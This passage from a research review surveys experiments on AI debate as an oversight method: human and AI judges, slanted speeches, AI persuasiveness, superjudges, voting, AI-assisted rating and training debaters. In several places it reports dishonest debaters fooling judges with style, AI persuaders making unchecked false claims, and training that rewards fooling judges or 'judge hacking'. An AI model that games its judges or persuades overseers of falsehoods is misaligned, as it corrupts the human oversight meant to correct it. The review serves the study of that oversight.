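In the science trial, people's general beliefs strongly affected their answers. Before the debates, those with the wrong general belief chose the correct specific statement only 20% of the time. Of the 92 people who read a debate and answered the same question again, 19 switched from wrong to right and 4 switched from right to wrong. This is good evidence that debate corrects more people than it misleads, at least on questions like these.

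The final accuracy is less impressive, because 53 of the 92 judges (58%) were right after the debate and guessing would score 50%. Judges started below 50% because Carro and colleagues had written the false statements to appeal to people with the wrong general belief. With so few judges, the 95% interval for the final accuracy runs from roughly 47% to 67%, so the trial doesn't show that judges who have read a debate do better than guessing. Those with the wrong general belief still scored slightly below 50% after the debate.

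Consultancy did not improve accuracy, but it raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. The comparison with debate is slightly uneven because, by chance, 60% of the consultancy judges held the correct general belief, compared with 51% of the debate judges. The consultancy judges therefore had fewer mistakes to correct. With groups of 80 and 92 people, the nine-point gap in final accuracy could also be due to chance. How judges changed their minds is stronger evidence for debate than their final accuracy.

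Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate corrects a person's understanding of a topic or only their answer to one question. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. They describe this as a benefit that transfers to related questions, but the result is not statistically significant (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests).

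They also point out that 58.4% is almost the same as the 57.6% reached by people who answered the question under debate. But the interval for the difference between the two groups runs from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the benefit could have transferred completely or not at all.

The questions were also simpler than the ones developers would need debate for. They were hard because people lacked knowledge, not because answering took long reasoning. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements from reliable sources but did not have experts in each field check them.

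### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues studied voting using existing data from three of their experiments. They sorted 216 people who had read debates into groups of three, giving 72 groups whose members had all read the same debate. The majority vote in each group was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When votes were weighted by each person's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. The improvement after the debate was statistically significant with both methods.

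Weighted voting had the highest accuracy of any procedure tried with people, but it was right for only two more of the 72 groups than simple voting. The gain from voting itself is about what we would expect from random errors cancelling out. Across the three experiments, 58.6% of people were right after the debate. If three judges with that accuracy made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right 62.8% of the time.

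Voting did little to help groups whose members mostly shared the wrong general belief. Even with weighted votes, those groups were right only 44.4% of the time, compared with 86.1% for the other groups.

In another experiment, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups by text chat for three to ten minutes. A coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate, though this gain was not significant after correction. After the discussion, accuracy was 62.2%. Average confidence meanwhile rose from 66 to 71.

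The same thing happened when each of 105 people discussed a debate with two AI models, which argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose only from 54.3% to 57.1% after the discussion, which could easily be chance, while average confidence rose from 71 to 76.

A developer who wants to use confidence should therefore record it before people talk to each other, when it helps identify correct judgments. In the debate and group-discussion experiments, 61.3% of all judges were right after the debate, compared with 74.0% of those who were at least 75% confident. Raising the cut-off to 85% improved accuracy by only one more percentage point and discarded nearly three-quarters of the judgments.

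### The same debates with AI judges

Most of the AI judges already knew many of the facts and chose correctly about 80% of the time before any debate. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may have been due to chance (p = 0.068), and that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues instructed some models to hold the correct or incorrect general belief. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 slightly further towards whichever belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the correct belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the incorrect one. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the incorrect belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it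 if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a model that kept the wrong answer may have been following the first instruction.

Discussion among AI judges could also spread mistakes. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone held the correct belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while one who alone held the incorrect belief switched to the right answer only 17.7% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

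Panels that mixed different models did better. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in these panels also had different demographic profiles, so it is unclear whether the models or the profiles caused the improvement. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not reliably help.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. This fits the hidden-text experiments, in which even weak AI judges improved a lot. It also means that a debate format that works with human judges may fail with the AI judges that developers would like to use instead.

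### Slanted speeches in detective stories

The first two trials gave both debaters the same instructions. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) changed how one side presented its case. It used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Only the debaters had the full story, and neither was allowed to invent facts.

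The researchers first generated an ordinary debate for each story. A language model then rewrote one side's arguments using one of four techniques, which changed the arguments' order, length, vocabulary or logic and were each aimed at a known weakness in human judgment. The rewritten side accused the real culprit in half the debates and the innocent suspect in the other half, so the researchers could separate the effect of presentation from the effect of being right.

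Each of 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit, with a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer. On average, slanting a side's speeches raised its chance of winning by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), or from 50% to about 59% in an otherwise even debate.

The estimated effects of the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was statistically significant on its own, and the data could not show whether some worked better than others. The evidence supports an effect of slanting in general, but it comes from only four stories.

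Liu and colleagues screened their slanted debates for persuasiveness. They showed each one to six AI models, kept it only if at least one model moved towards the slanted side and none moved away, and regenerated it if it failed. The 8.6 points therefore overstate the effect of an average attempt at rhetoric.

This selection matters less for safety, because a debater trained to win would also keep whatever worked. But it would learn from the judges it faced. AI models and people reacted differently to debates in the science trial, so a debater that could test its speeches on people might find more effective ones.

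The other, more serious limit is that the opponent's speeches were the same as in the ordinary debate, so no opponent pointed out a faulty inference or told the judge that an impressive term added nothing. Debate is supposed to protect judges by giving the opponent a reason to do this. The trial shows that people are vulnerable when the opponent ignores the slant, but it didn't test whether an answer from the opponent would protect them.

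Some evidence suggests that an answer would help. After giving their verdicts, 88 participants, or 30% of those who had read a slanted debate, correctly identified the slanted side. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. But some of them may have called a side slanted because they had already rejected it. A better test would have the opponent expose the slant in half the debates and compare the verdicts.

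Judges may also have favoured whoever spoke first. They were right 63% of the time when the first speaker accused the real culprit and 41% of the time when the second speaker did. In both cases, about six in ten judges agreed with the first speaker. But the speaking order was fixed within each story, so the first speakers may have had the more plausible suspects. Running each story in both orders would have shown which explanation was right.

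These accuracy figures average about 52%, so people did little better than guessing after the debates. Presentation probably has more influence when the evidence does not settle the question. Of the 242 participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time and the others 46%. Focusing on physical evidence may be a useful habit to teach judges, or it may just have worked well in these stories.

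### Debate on questions without a right answer

An earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), looked at whether debaters adapt to the judge when there is no correct answer to defend. Four language models debated 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions. The judge was also a language model, so the results do not show how people would react.

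The researchers first asked each model every question several times and in different words. They kept only the questions that all the models answered consistently, and treated those answers as the models' prior beliefs. A model then read a description of a judge who would probably disagree with it, and chose which side to defend. For example, a model that had put duty above revenge would read that the judge was vindictive.

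Models tended to choose the side the judge favored. If both debaters can do this, neither will argue for the other side, and the debate loses its purpose. Assigning the sides prevents this, but one debater may then have to defend a position that contradicts its usual answer.

The models were more persuasive when they defended the answers they usually gave. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge may have leaned towards the same answers before the debate, since language models learn from similar text. Another model compared the arguments directly and rated those against the debater's usual answer higher in quality, particularly in clarity and relevance. A judge who rewards clear writing would therefore sometimes side with a debater who argued against the answer it usually gives.

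When debaters took turns, the second speaker had an advantage, perhaps because nobody could answer the last speech. This was the opposite of the order effect in the detective stories. Researchers can avoid such effects by having both debaters write at the same time and varying the order of their speeches across judges, as in the science trial.

### AI against expert persuaders

Most earlier debate experiments with human judges used human debaters or language models from 2024 or earlier. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measures how much more persuasive newer models are than humans. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three experiments, a person or an AI model tried to persuade them of a position on a British policy issue.

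The AI models moved people's attitudes about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. Ordinary online workers moved them 4.7 points, and professional canvassers 6.9. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points, although they had helped choose the issues, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win £1,000.

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool for practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The debaters did catch up with the AI when it had to keep its messages as short as theirs and write them as slowly.

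The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, while the debaters wrote 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 with the limits on length and speed. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very closely, and more closely than the number of accurate claims did.

Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied (0.05). This may help explain why, in the science trial, consultancy raised judges' confidence but not their accuracy, since a person who hears many claims from one side feels better informed whether or not the claims are true.

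In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 payment to charity. An AI model raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, most of the effect on attitudes had faded. That would not protect a training process, because it records a judge's verdict straight after the debate.

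These conversations had one persuader and no opponent, and they were about policies on which there was no correct answer, so they do not show that AI debaters can make judges choose false answers. But they do limit what developers can conclude from earlier results. In 2023, judges were right in 84% of debates, but most of the debaters were students, less accomplished than the champions AI has since beaten. That result is therefore weak evidence of how people would judge a debate in which a current model argues the false side.

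Judges could be less or more accurate with stronger debaters. The honest debater would become more persuasive too, and Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges became more accurate as debaters improved. A word limit should also remove much of the advantage of saying more. But refuting a false claim often takes more words than making one, so a strict limit may hurt the honest side more. Researchers would have to measure accuracy again with current models under the same rules.

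The case against relying on a single adviser is stronger. If people cannot tell true claims from false ones when nobody challenges those claims, a more persuasive adviser can do more damage.

### How debate can help while style still matters

The trials are compatible because they tested different things. The COVID-19 and science trials compared people's verdicts before and after debates in which both sides had the same instructions. Liu and colleagues altered the style of only one side. Debate can correct more people than it misleads and still let the side with the more effective presentation win more often than its evidence justifies.

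The effect sizes suggest that presentation could matter a great deal. The COVID-19 judges were right 63.2% of the time before a debate and 70.1% afterwards. If the dishonest debaters alone had used techniques as effective as those in the detective stories, final accuracy would have been about 61.5%, slightly lower than with no debate. If both sides had used the techniques equally well, the effects might have cancelled out and left the gain intact.

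This calculation probably exaggerates the danger, since it takes the effect from debates that left judges close to guessing and from opponents who never responded. Even a smaller effect would be a problem for the theory of debate if it appeared on most questions, because Irving's proposal for handling systematic errors assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions.

It is uncertain whether both sides would use such techniques equally. An honest debater can write as impressively as a dishonest one, but it can often win on the evidence. A dishonest debater has less evidence, so it has more to gain from style. None of the three trials trained its debaters against human judges, so the debaters had no chance to learn which styles persuade people or how to expose an opponent's use of them.

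## Choosing, training, assisting and combining judges

If debaters can learn which styles persuade people, developers can respond by choosing better judges, training them, combining their verdicts or giving them AI help. Averaging many labels already reduces random errors, so each of these methods adds little unless it also reduces mistakes that judges share.

### Looking for superjudges

The idea of a "superjudge" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study whose leaders included the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. Thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of world events for a tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. The organisers scored each forecast once the outcome was known. After the first year, the project put the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams.

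A high score in one year could be luck. Suppose 100 equally able judges, each right 65% of the time, answer 20 questions. The ten with the best scores will average more than 80%, but only about 65% on the next 20. Superforecasters, by contrast, stayed accurate for years, according to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They could also work with limited time and information, and seemed less prone to cognitive biases than other forecasters. A developer who selects judges would need to retest them on new questions.

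Irving and Askell suggest screening judges by comparing a candidate's verdicts with those of other judges, of people who had more time, or of known experts. Comparing candidates with other judges is easy, but it favours people who make common mistakes. There is evidence that expertise reduces bias, but choosing experts is also risky, because expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts.

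Asking people how well they judge doesn't seem to be a good way to choose judges either. In the detective-story trial, Liu and colleagues found that judges who reported more experience were no more accurate, and that the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Debate researchers have rarely tested directly whether selecting judges helps. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues kept the better half of their pilot judges but did not compare them with the other half on the main task, so their study doesn't show how much selection helped.

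Skill at forecasting may not carry over to judging arguments. Training pushes a debater toward whatever fools its judges, including superjudges, whereas nobody arranges world events to fool forecasters. Forecasters can also spend days on research and revise their estimates, and they eventually learn what happened. A judge may have only ten minutes with a transcript and may never learn the right answer.

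Selection reduces random error by removing careless judges. It reduces systematic error only if the screening includes questions that judges with that bias would get wrong. For example, a judge who trusts any confident answer will pass a test in which the confident answers are usually right.

### Training and practice

The Good Judgment Project also tested training by randomly assigning volunteers to it. The course took about an hour and taught forecasters, for example, to start from how often similar events have happened. It improved accuracy by roughly 10% over the following year, and Irving and Askell report that brief training still helped after one to two years. Volunteers who worked in teams also did better than those who worked alone.

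In 2021, Satopää, Tetlock, Mellers and a colleague used a statistical model to find the sources of these improvements. They found that training, teamwork and selecting top forecasters consistently helped in part by reducing noise, the random scatter in people's forecasts. This is less encouraging for AI training, because a reward model already averages out much of the noise in its labels.

The closest evidence about judging AI outputs comes from *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025). Paid online raters, who could search the web, checked whether single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model were factually accurate. The researchers compared their verdicts with ratings from higher-quality human raters. Without AI help, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time in the first wave of the study and 82.7% in a later wave, when the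 same pool of raters had more practice.

The gain of 7.6 points is larger than the benefit of any kind of AI help in the study. But the study did not randomly assign raters to practise, and weaker raters may have been less likely to return. The raters also practised on the same kind of task they were later tested on, so the result does not show whether better judgment in one subject would transfer to another.

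### Voting when judges share mistakes

By Condorcet's jury theorem, a large panel's majority is almost certain to be right if each judge is right more than half the time and their mistakes are independent. Judges who have all read the same misleading speech share some mistakes, so extra votes help less. A standard formula estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

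Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 9 / 3.4, or about 2.6, independent votes. Adding judges can never raise this number above 1/ρ, which is about 3.3 here. The formula measures the random variation left in the average vote, so it is only a rough guide to how often the majority will be right.

Suppose each of nine judges is right on 70% of questions overall. Four-fifths of the questions are straightforward, and each judge is right on 82.5% of them. The rest are misleading, and each judge is right on 20% of those. Within each type, the judges err independently. The correlation between two judges' errors across all the questions is then about 0.3.

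The majority is right on about 79.5% of all questions. Nine fully independent judges with the same individual accuracy would reach 90%, and three would reach 78%, so the estimate of 2.6 votes is about right. Voting removes random errors on the straightforward questions, but it lowers accuracy on the misleading ones from 20% to about 2%.

Real raters also tend to make the same mistakes. Jain and colleagues collected an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence in the first wave, and majority voting raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. If the mistakes had been independent, a majority vote of just three raters would have reached about 84%.

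Developers can lower ρ by combining judges who make different kinds of mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, published in October 2026, measured a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two AI models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between a model's errors and a human panel's. By the formula, the two models together are worth 1.25 votes, while a model and a human panel are worth 1.4.

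Old data from before the researchers' rating website existed also skewed their comparison of panels with and without AI help. Some questions had more than seven ratings from people without help but only about three from people with it. The larger panels voted more accurately, so the help looked harmful on those questions until the researchers removed the old data.

### Weighting confident judges

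A majority vote gives every judge equal weight, which wastes information if some are much better than others. If their mistakes are independent, the best weight for a judge who is right with probability p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). For example, if one judge is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, their weights are 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The best judge then always outvotes the other two, and the panel is right 90% of the time. A simple majority would be right only 79% of the time.

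Weighting can also reduce accuracy. If the first judge claims to be 90% accurate but is right only 60% of the time, following that judge gives 60% accuracy, while a simple majority would give about 65%.

In 2010, Bahrami and colleagues tested whether people can weight each other's confidence through conversation. Pairs of people watched two brief displays and decided which one contained a faint target. When they disagreed, they discussed it and gave a joint answer. Pairs who were similarly good at spotting the target did better together than their better member did alone, while badly matched pairs did worse than that member alone.

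The results fitted a model in which each person honestly communicates how confident they are. If s₁ and s₂ measure how sensitive each person is to the target, the pair's sensitivity is:

s_pair = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

Two equally sensitive people are about 41% more sensitive when they work together. If one is less than about 41% as sensitive as the other, the better person would do better alone. This is because the pair treats "fairly sure" as meaning the same thing from both of them, which gives the less sensitive person's confidence too much weight.

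Weighting answers by confidence works when confident answers are more likely to be right. In Bahrami's task, a wrong answer usually came from a weak and uncertain impression. In a debate, a persuasive speech may lead a judge to a wrong answer and make the judge more confident in it. The weighting then gives extra influence to the judges who were fooled. This may be why weighted voting did only slightly better than simple voting in the science trial.

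One option on UK AISI's agenda is to give less weight to raters whose confidence has proved unreliable. This would guard against people who are always sure of themselves, but developers would need questions with known answers to do it.

### Discussion in small groups

Voting alone cannot correct a mistake that most judges share, but discussion might, because one person who sees the problem can explain it to the others. Navajas and colleagues tested this in 2018 with 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires. The audience first answered general-knowledge questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. Some of them then discussed the questions in groups of five and agreed on answers. The average of just four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual answers given before the discussions.

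An average of 5,180 estimates contains very little random error, so most of its error must be systematic. The average of four groups' answers could be more accurate only if discussion had removed some of that systematic error. The experiment is therefore some of the best evidence that discussion reduces more than random error. The groups also talked separately, so a mistake that spread through one group could not spread to the others.

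But nobody in the audience was trying to mislead anyone, and people can often work out a height or a distance from things they know. When Carro and colleagues had people discuss a debate they had all read, the discussion made them more confident but no more or less accurate. They may have had less to tell each other because they had all read the same transcript. Discussion might help more if each judge saw a different part of the evidence, though debate researchers would have to test this.

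### Critiques written by AI models

AI help can provide knowledge or skills that every judge in a group lacks. In the simplest form of this help, one model critiques another model's output and a person reads both. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who did not.

Saunders and colleagues also found that models were better at recognising a poor answer than at explaining what was wrong with it. Critiques therefore have the same weakness as debate, where a debater may be unable to pinpoint the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

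In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in computer programs. For naturally occurring bugs, reviewers preferred its critiques to those written by people in 63% of cases. It sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it did so less often than the model alone. Jain and colleagues point out that although CriticGPT outperformed individual people, it did not help the team of human and AI outperform the AI alone.

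Critiques can reduce systematic error when they point out something that nearly every judge would miss. They can also introduce it, because every judge who reads the same bad critique may make the same mistake.

### When people rely on the AI too much or too little

Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is given the answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of having a rater.

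Jain and colleagues tried to find a kind of help that avoids both problems. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning, and gave a verdict and a confidence score. They compared raters who had no help with nine groups that each saw a different version of this information. The researchers focused on the 280 sentences the fact-checker was least confident about. It was right on about 60% of these, while raters without help were right on 69.3%.

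Showing raters only the search results and the selected quotations raised their accuracy to 73.3%. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly, and from 61.5% to 64.0% on those it had got wrong. The smaller increase may be chance, but it shows no sign of over-reliance.

People who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts were affected more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. When it was right, their accuracy was 86%. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help, so their overall accuracy did not improve.

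One group saw two AI-written arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate, similar to a single-turn debate. The arguments did not cause over-reliance, but they did not help either, and people did significantly better with the quotations alone. This matches what Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 with arguments written by people.

In the later wave of the study, when raters were more experienced, the quotations that had helped most no longer produced a significant improvement. Showing the fact-checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. A developer would therefore need to keep testing any form of help on the raters who use it.

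Confirmation bias makes over-reliance harder to fix. People who have already seen an answer tend to look for evidence that supports it and give less weight to evidence against it. *Confirmation bias* studied how well simple oversight methods worked when people were told that a model was right most of the time but not always. It also reanalysed data from earlier, more optimistic work, whose positive results probably depended on people knowing things that the model did not. That advantage shrinks as models learn more.

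The same could apply to the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues. Their assistant was wrong on about a third of the questions, so people had many mistakes to catch.

Jain and colleagues cite evidence that people rely less on an AI system if they answer before seeing its suggestion. But answering first takes more time, and people who have committed to a wrong answer may defend it against good advice.

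### When a person and an AI beat both

Suppose a person has the final say over an AI system's answers. Let a be the share of questions the AI gets right, q₁ the share of its right answers that the person keeps, and q₀ the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects. Their joint accuracy is:

a·q₁ + (1 − a)·q₀

A person and an AI together beat the AI alone only if the person corrects more answers than they spoil, or (1 − a)·q₀ > a·(1 − q₁), where a is the share of questions the AI gets right, q₀ is the share of its mistakes the person corrects, and q₁ is the share of its right answers the person keeps. If the AI is right on 90 of 100 questions and the person wrongly rejects 5% of its right answers, they spoil 4.5 answers on average and have to correct 45% of the AI's mistakes to break even. If the AI is right on 99 questions, the same person spoils about five answers and has only one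 mistake to correct. Once the AI is accurate enough, a person's occasional errors can therefore cancel out the benefit of their review.

Developers can avoid some of this damage by asking people only about the answers the AI is most likely to have got wrong. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, who described Google DeepMind's approach in 2024, call this hybridisation. In the version Jain and colleagues tested, the AI fact-checker judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgements that matched its final verdict. When confidence was 62% or lower, human raters decided by majority vote instead.

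Under that rule, 280 of the 1,918 sentences (15%) went to people. On those sentences, people working without AI help were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the fact-checker. Using their answers raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. Using answers from people who could see the AI's quotations raised it to 91.3%.

The size of the last improvement is uncertain because the raters who saw the quotations worked later than those who did not, and many could have had more practice. When practised raters later worked without any help, the combined accuracy was 90.3%. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off because it worked best on these same sentences, so the combination looks slightly better than it would on new ones.

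Later studies found smaller benefits on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and more than 420 people on questions about science, facts, long texts and deception. The October 2026 study used 416 raters and 3,957 items related to AI safety, including unsafe plans and deceptive behaviour by AI systems.

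| Study | People, by vote | AI alone | Combined, without AI help for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* | 62.5% | 65.3% | No consistent gain over the better source |

In the October study, people were right and the AI was wrong on 12.7% of items, and the AI was right and people were wrong on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right on 78.0% of items. The researchers tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and judges, but even the best rule for choosing between the two in each combination scored on average 0.3 points below the better single source.

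The rules failed because neither the model's stated confidence nor the level of agreement within a human panel predicted well enough who was right. In a random pair of Claude Sonnet's answers, one right and one wrong, the model stated higher confidence in the right one about 73% of the time. Human panels agreed more strongly on the right answer in 64% of such pairs of their own answers. Guessing would give 50%. Sending uncertain answers to people also doesn't catch confident wrong answers, which training against human judges tends to produce.

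### Help that removes useful disagreement

Both studies also gave people help meant to make them consider alternatives. Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, on questions where the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. But they had mostly learned to accept good suggestions, since their accuracy improved by 17.4 points when the AI's suggestion was right and by only 5.3 points, which was not significant, when it was wrong.

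The October study showed people three possible answers in random order, without saying which the model preferred. Overall accuracy hardly changed, falling from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on questions the model had got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Per 100 questions, they correctly answered about 7 that the model had got wrong, instead of about 13. As a result, someone who always knew whether to trust the person or the model would have been right on about 72% of questions instead of 78%.

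Raters often missed the right answer even when it was among the options. In a test that involved detecting lies by AI models, raters who picked one of the listed answers chose the right one only 11% of the time when the model ranked a wrong answer first. They could not see the ranking, so they were not copying the top answer. The explanations may have made the wrong options look better.

Xu and colleagues tested another method, which divided each question into smaller parts and gave people the parts the model was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories and by 10 points on factual searches, but did not improve it on three tests of deception. The researchers suspect that the smaller questions covered the topic of a conversation but not whether the AI was behaving deceptively.

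In the October study, a revised version of the method raised overall accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5%, but again made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes. For one set of questions about different cultures, the model had already filled in 96% of the smaller answers, so people mostly reviewed its work.

Both kinds of help also made people worse at recognising unsafe plans, though better at recognising safe ones. People recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% when they saw the three possible answers, and 84.9% when the model divided up the question. A developer who looked only at average accuracy could miss this drop, even though accepting an unsafe plan may do far more harm than questioning a safe one.

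The October researchers did not assign people to the conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of these results. The model also helped without searching the web, which may be why showing its three answers lowered accuracy on one set of factual questions by 26 points. Still, Jain and colleagues also found over-reliance in an experiment with a different model and task. Showing people evidence they can check themselves looks safer than suggesting answers, though this conclusion is based mainly on one study of fact-checking.

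These studies also needed an answer key, which developers do not have for many questions about values. Jain and colleagues argue that people will remain useful for such questions because humans are by definition more accurate about human preferences. A commenter on the 2024 post by Bridgers and colleagues disagreed, writing that people answer differently in different contexts and may reject their own answer when asked about it. If so, people may also need help answering questions about their own values, and researchers would find it harder to tell whether that help had improved the answers or steered them.

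### From an appeal to a funded programme

When Irving and Askell published their paper in 2019, OpenAI announced that it was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists. Irving later joined UK AISI, whose cognitive science agenda turns several of the paper's questions into research problems. The agenda is part of the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million that the institute launched with partners in 2025 to pay for outside research.

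The part of the agenda on systematic human error describes a model that knows more than the people rating it. They may have help from other AI systems, but these also know less than the model. UK AISI asks researchers to design a rating process that still produces a good model. Besides weighting, voting and discussion, it suggests studying:

- whether people can judge an expert model's trustworthiness from surface features, such as its tone, as they sometimes can with human experts
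- which questions people should put to a model to find out whether its answer is right
- how people should use a large number of weaker AI assistants without ignoring them or following them slavishly
- whether people can tell which copy of a model is right when one copy points out flaws in the other's argument

The first suggestion could cause problems if developers used those features in training. Hosking and colleagues found that people missed most of the errors in assertive responses, and a model rewarded for sounding trustworthy would learn to sound that way.

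In another part of its agenda, UK AISI asks researchers to test oversight methods with people, who can also play the AI systems if current models are not yet capable enough. It justifies this with the OpenAI experiments on physics questions, which exposed ambiguous and obfuscated arguments before anyone had trained an AI system to use them. It proposes human trials of prover-estimator debate, an attempt to replicate the benefit of cross-examination, and small trials to improve the design of later experiments.

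The agenda contains little about superjudges. Weighting raters by how reliable their confidence has been is a mild form of selection, but none of the listed problems involves finding unusually good judges, training them and checking whether their ability transfers to new subjects.

Several members of the Google DeepMind team left to found Sampura Research, a non-profit doing similar work. It plans to spend its first six months building better judges, by which it means people, AI systems or combinations of the two. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has awarded it an initial $11 million grant, of which $4 million is pledged for after the first year.

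A commenter on Sampura's announcement questioned whether this would make AI safer. The easiest way to improve a judge's score might be to develop methods that help people supervise AI systems on ordinary tasks. Developers could use those methods to make models more capable as well as safer, so the work might advance capability and safety at the same speed.

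## Whether better judgments produce better-behaved models, 2024 to 2026

A better judge makes AI safer only if models trained on that judge's verdicts behave better. The 2019 argument and the debate safety case both depend on this being true, but most experiments on judges don't test it. They show judges a fixed set of answers or debates and count the correct verdicts. Training changes what the judge sees, because the model keeps adjusting its outputs towards whatever the judge approves.

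### What fixed outputs can show

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a critic helps a weak AI judge label a stronger model's answers. The stronger model attempted programming problems or abstract visual puzzles, and a second copy of it, the critic, said whether it agreed with the answer. Neither copy had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. In the comparison condition, the model defended its answer without a critic.

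The researchers scored judges on how well they identified both right and wrong answers. In three of five pairs of models, the critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points, although one of these gains shrank to 7 points with simpler instructions. In the other two pairs, the critic made no significant difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims, but with only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis. In one of the pairs that did not benefit, the judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 31% with one.

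Where the critic helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. This matters for training because accepting a wrong answer teaches the model to produce more like it, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. But Elasky and colleagues did not train a model on the labels, and they warn that better labels do not guarantee a better model.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) explain in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* that tests of this kind show only how training is likely to begin. A closer substitute for training is to generate many answers and keep the one the judge rates highest. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) did this with ten programming questions in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*. With up to 20 answers to choose from, the judge accepted the selected answers more often, but they were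 less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. This method can still find only behaviour the model already shows occasionally, whereas training can gradually build up behaviour the original model would almost never produce.

### Training models to win debates

In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues reported the first evidence that training models to win debates makes judges more accurate. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, to debate stories that the judge could not read. The model first imitated transcripts of earlier debates, then debated copies of itself. For each speech, the model wrote two versions, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had trained on human judges' verdicts in earlier debate studies, so human answers influenced the reward even though no person judged the new debates.

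Training raised the model's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the researchers rewarded the debaters only for winning. Training consultants in a similar way did not clearly change the judge's accuracy.

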